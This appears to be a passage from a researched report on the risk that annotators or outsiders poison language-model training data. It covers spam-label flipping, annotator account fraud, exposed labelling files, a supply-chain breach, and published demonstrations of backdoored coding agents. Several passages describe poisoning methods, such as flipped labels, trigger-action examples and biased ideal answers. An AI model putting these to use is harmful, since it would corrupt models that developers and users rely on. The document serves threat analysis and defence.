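Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. At least four large attempts took place between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so this is a first-hand account from the defenders.

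However, Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through. The spammers also had an advantage over a hired annotator, because they could write the messages as well as label them, presumably from accounts they controlled. Google would have noticed the largest campaigns most easily, so smaller ones may be missing from the count.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user contributes to the training data, testing every new filter on a trusted set of messages, and comparing its verdicts with the old filter's on the same mail. The comparison seems well suited to targeted attacks. If an attack let one sender's spam through, sorting the changed verdicts by sender would show that they all concerned that sender, unless routine retraining had changed many others too. The comparison works only if the attack hasn't affected the older filter.

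Attackers also use feedback against other people's content. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. This resembles label flipping, but the ratings could affect the ranking directly, without training a model. The best-known case of votes helping to change a chatbot's model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it involved no attacker.

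### Annotators who cheat for pay

Fraud among hired annotators is well documented, but the people behind it do it to earn money rather than to change how a model behaves. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, undercover reporters joined online groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays more in Europe and North America than in poorer countries, so a resident of a high-wage country provides the account, someone elsewhere does the work, and the two split the money.

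Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts. One trader claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, and another complained that 40 of his had been blocked. The reporters paid $100 for an account, but the seller demanded another $50 and never handed over the account, so some sellers cheat their buyers. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it.

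AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary.

One worker told the reporters that poor work got accounts suspended, so a renter who wants to keep earning has a reason to label carefully. But renting weakens both voting and limits on how much each person may label, because the person labeling isn't the person who was verified. At the seller's first asking price of $70 per account, the 350 accounts that one attacker needed in the earlier voting example would cost $24,500, although blocked accounts and dishonest sellers would push the real cost much higher.

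Other fraud does corrupt the data. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale AI programme that trained Google's models. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and AI-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one team. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

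Someone who submits gibberish spreads errors across whatever items they are given, so this kind of fraud is closer to accidental broad poisoning than to a targeted attack. It could still help a saboteur, because a few strange labels are harder to notice in a messy dataset.

Annotators who secretly use AI cause a different problem. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes private WhatsApp groups where workers share tricks, such as having existing AI models do their work. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, their three votes may provide little more information than one.

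### Exposed files and stolen data

Security failures at labelling companies have given outsiders access to parts of the pipeline, but the published accounts don't show anyone changing a label. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. They included at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot, and spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality" or "cheating".

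Editing access is the more serious problem. If the guidelines were among the editable files, an outsider could have reworded one and changed honest annotators' answers without editing the label database. Changing a "cheating" mark might have kept an accomplice on a project. Ticong doesn't report anyone doing either. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. Hackers planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four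 terabytes, including source code and database records. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

What Nolan describes is theft, not tampering, although some stolen credentials would let an intruder alter records as well as copy them.

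Stolen information could also make a later attack more effective. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) argues that knowing how OpenAI collects its data could help attackers poison it. This is a security company's prediction rather than an observation, but it fits the FLIP experiments, in which the backdoor worked far better when the attacker had more of the training images.

### Demonstrations by security teams

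Security researchers have also attacked post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant or agent. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, which Microsoft published in November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents. Possible results include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

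A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, so an attacker can poison one without changing any labels. A poisoned dataset could include flipped labels, but the most direct way to teach an agent a malicious command is to write an example that contains it, which an annotator who only chooses between two existing answers can't do.

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three ways to corrupt an agent. The most direct is data injection, in which the attacker adds whole examples to the fine-tuning data, each pairing a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. ServiceNow suggests that in practice an attacker could contribute such examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust.

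The closest label-based result is the coin-flip experiment on insecure code, and even there the attacker dictated the code before voting for it.

### Would anyone hear about a successful attack?

For a case to become public, the developer would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to particular labels, establish that someone had flipped them deliberately, and announce it. Proving intent is harder than noticing the behaviour, but even noticing it is hard with backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that poisoned models behave normally under almost all conditions. Testers could find a bias towards one product more easily, but they might take it for an ordinary quirk.

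Companies also have reasons not to disclose an attack. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, argues that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage operations, since victims don't want to publicise a compromise and attackers gain nothing by advertising it. Breach-notification laws generally concern personal data, so a developer that found 30 flipped labels about an accounting product would probably have no legal duty to tell the public.

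Suppose annotators had carried out ten successful attacks, each with a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and it would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of the ten did would be about 0.1%. Nobody knows how likely an attack is to become public, but the chance is probably low because these attacks are hard to detect.

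The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a large trade in flipped labels than against flipping by one person. Account fraud reached the press because it involves many people. Sellers advertise, workers talk to reporters, and companies write memos about it. Anyone recruiting dozens of annotators to promote a product would run a similar risk of exposure, but a single specialist or a manager at a labelling company would not have to recruit anyone.

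### Why an attacker might choose another route

Most other ways to poison a language model let the attacker write text, and several don't require getting hired.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing web pages | Whole documents | The developer must collect them, and later training may weaken the effect |
| Contributing to an open dataset | Whole examples | A developer must choose that dataset |
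| Chatting and voting | Prompts, votes and much of the answers | The developer may filter the votes or not use them |
| Working as an annotator | Often only the labels | The attacker must reach enough items on the right topic |

The pretraining experiments described earlier suggest that poisoning through web pages may take very few documents. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, notes that a few hundred files can easily escape detection because the training data are so large and varied. But making a chatbot recommend a product in ordinary conversations is a different task from planting a backdoor, and web pages might be less effective at it.

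Annotators also rarely know which of their labels matter. According to 凤凰网, Katya, the Mercor worker mentioned earlier, had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people on a project that stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled. On her next project, she rated conversations in which many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. An attacker hoping to promote accounting software could wait months for a relevant item, and would then have no way to tell which model the label would train.

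These obstacles matter less to a specialist who labels most of a narrow topic, or to an insider who can see the whole project. Some annotators also do work that gives them more influence than labeling does. On Katya's first project, the workers wrote the questions, the ideal answers and the criteria for judging answers. A dishonest worker could write a bias into the ideal answers without flipping any labels.
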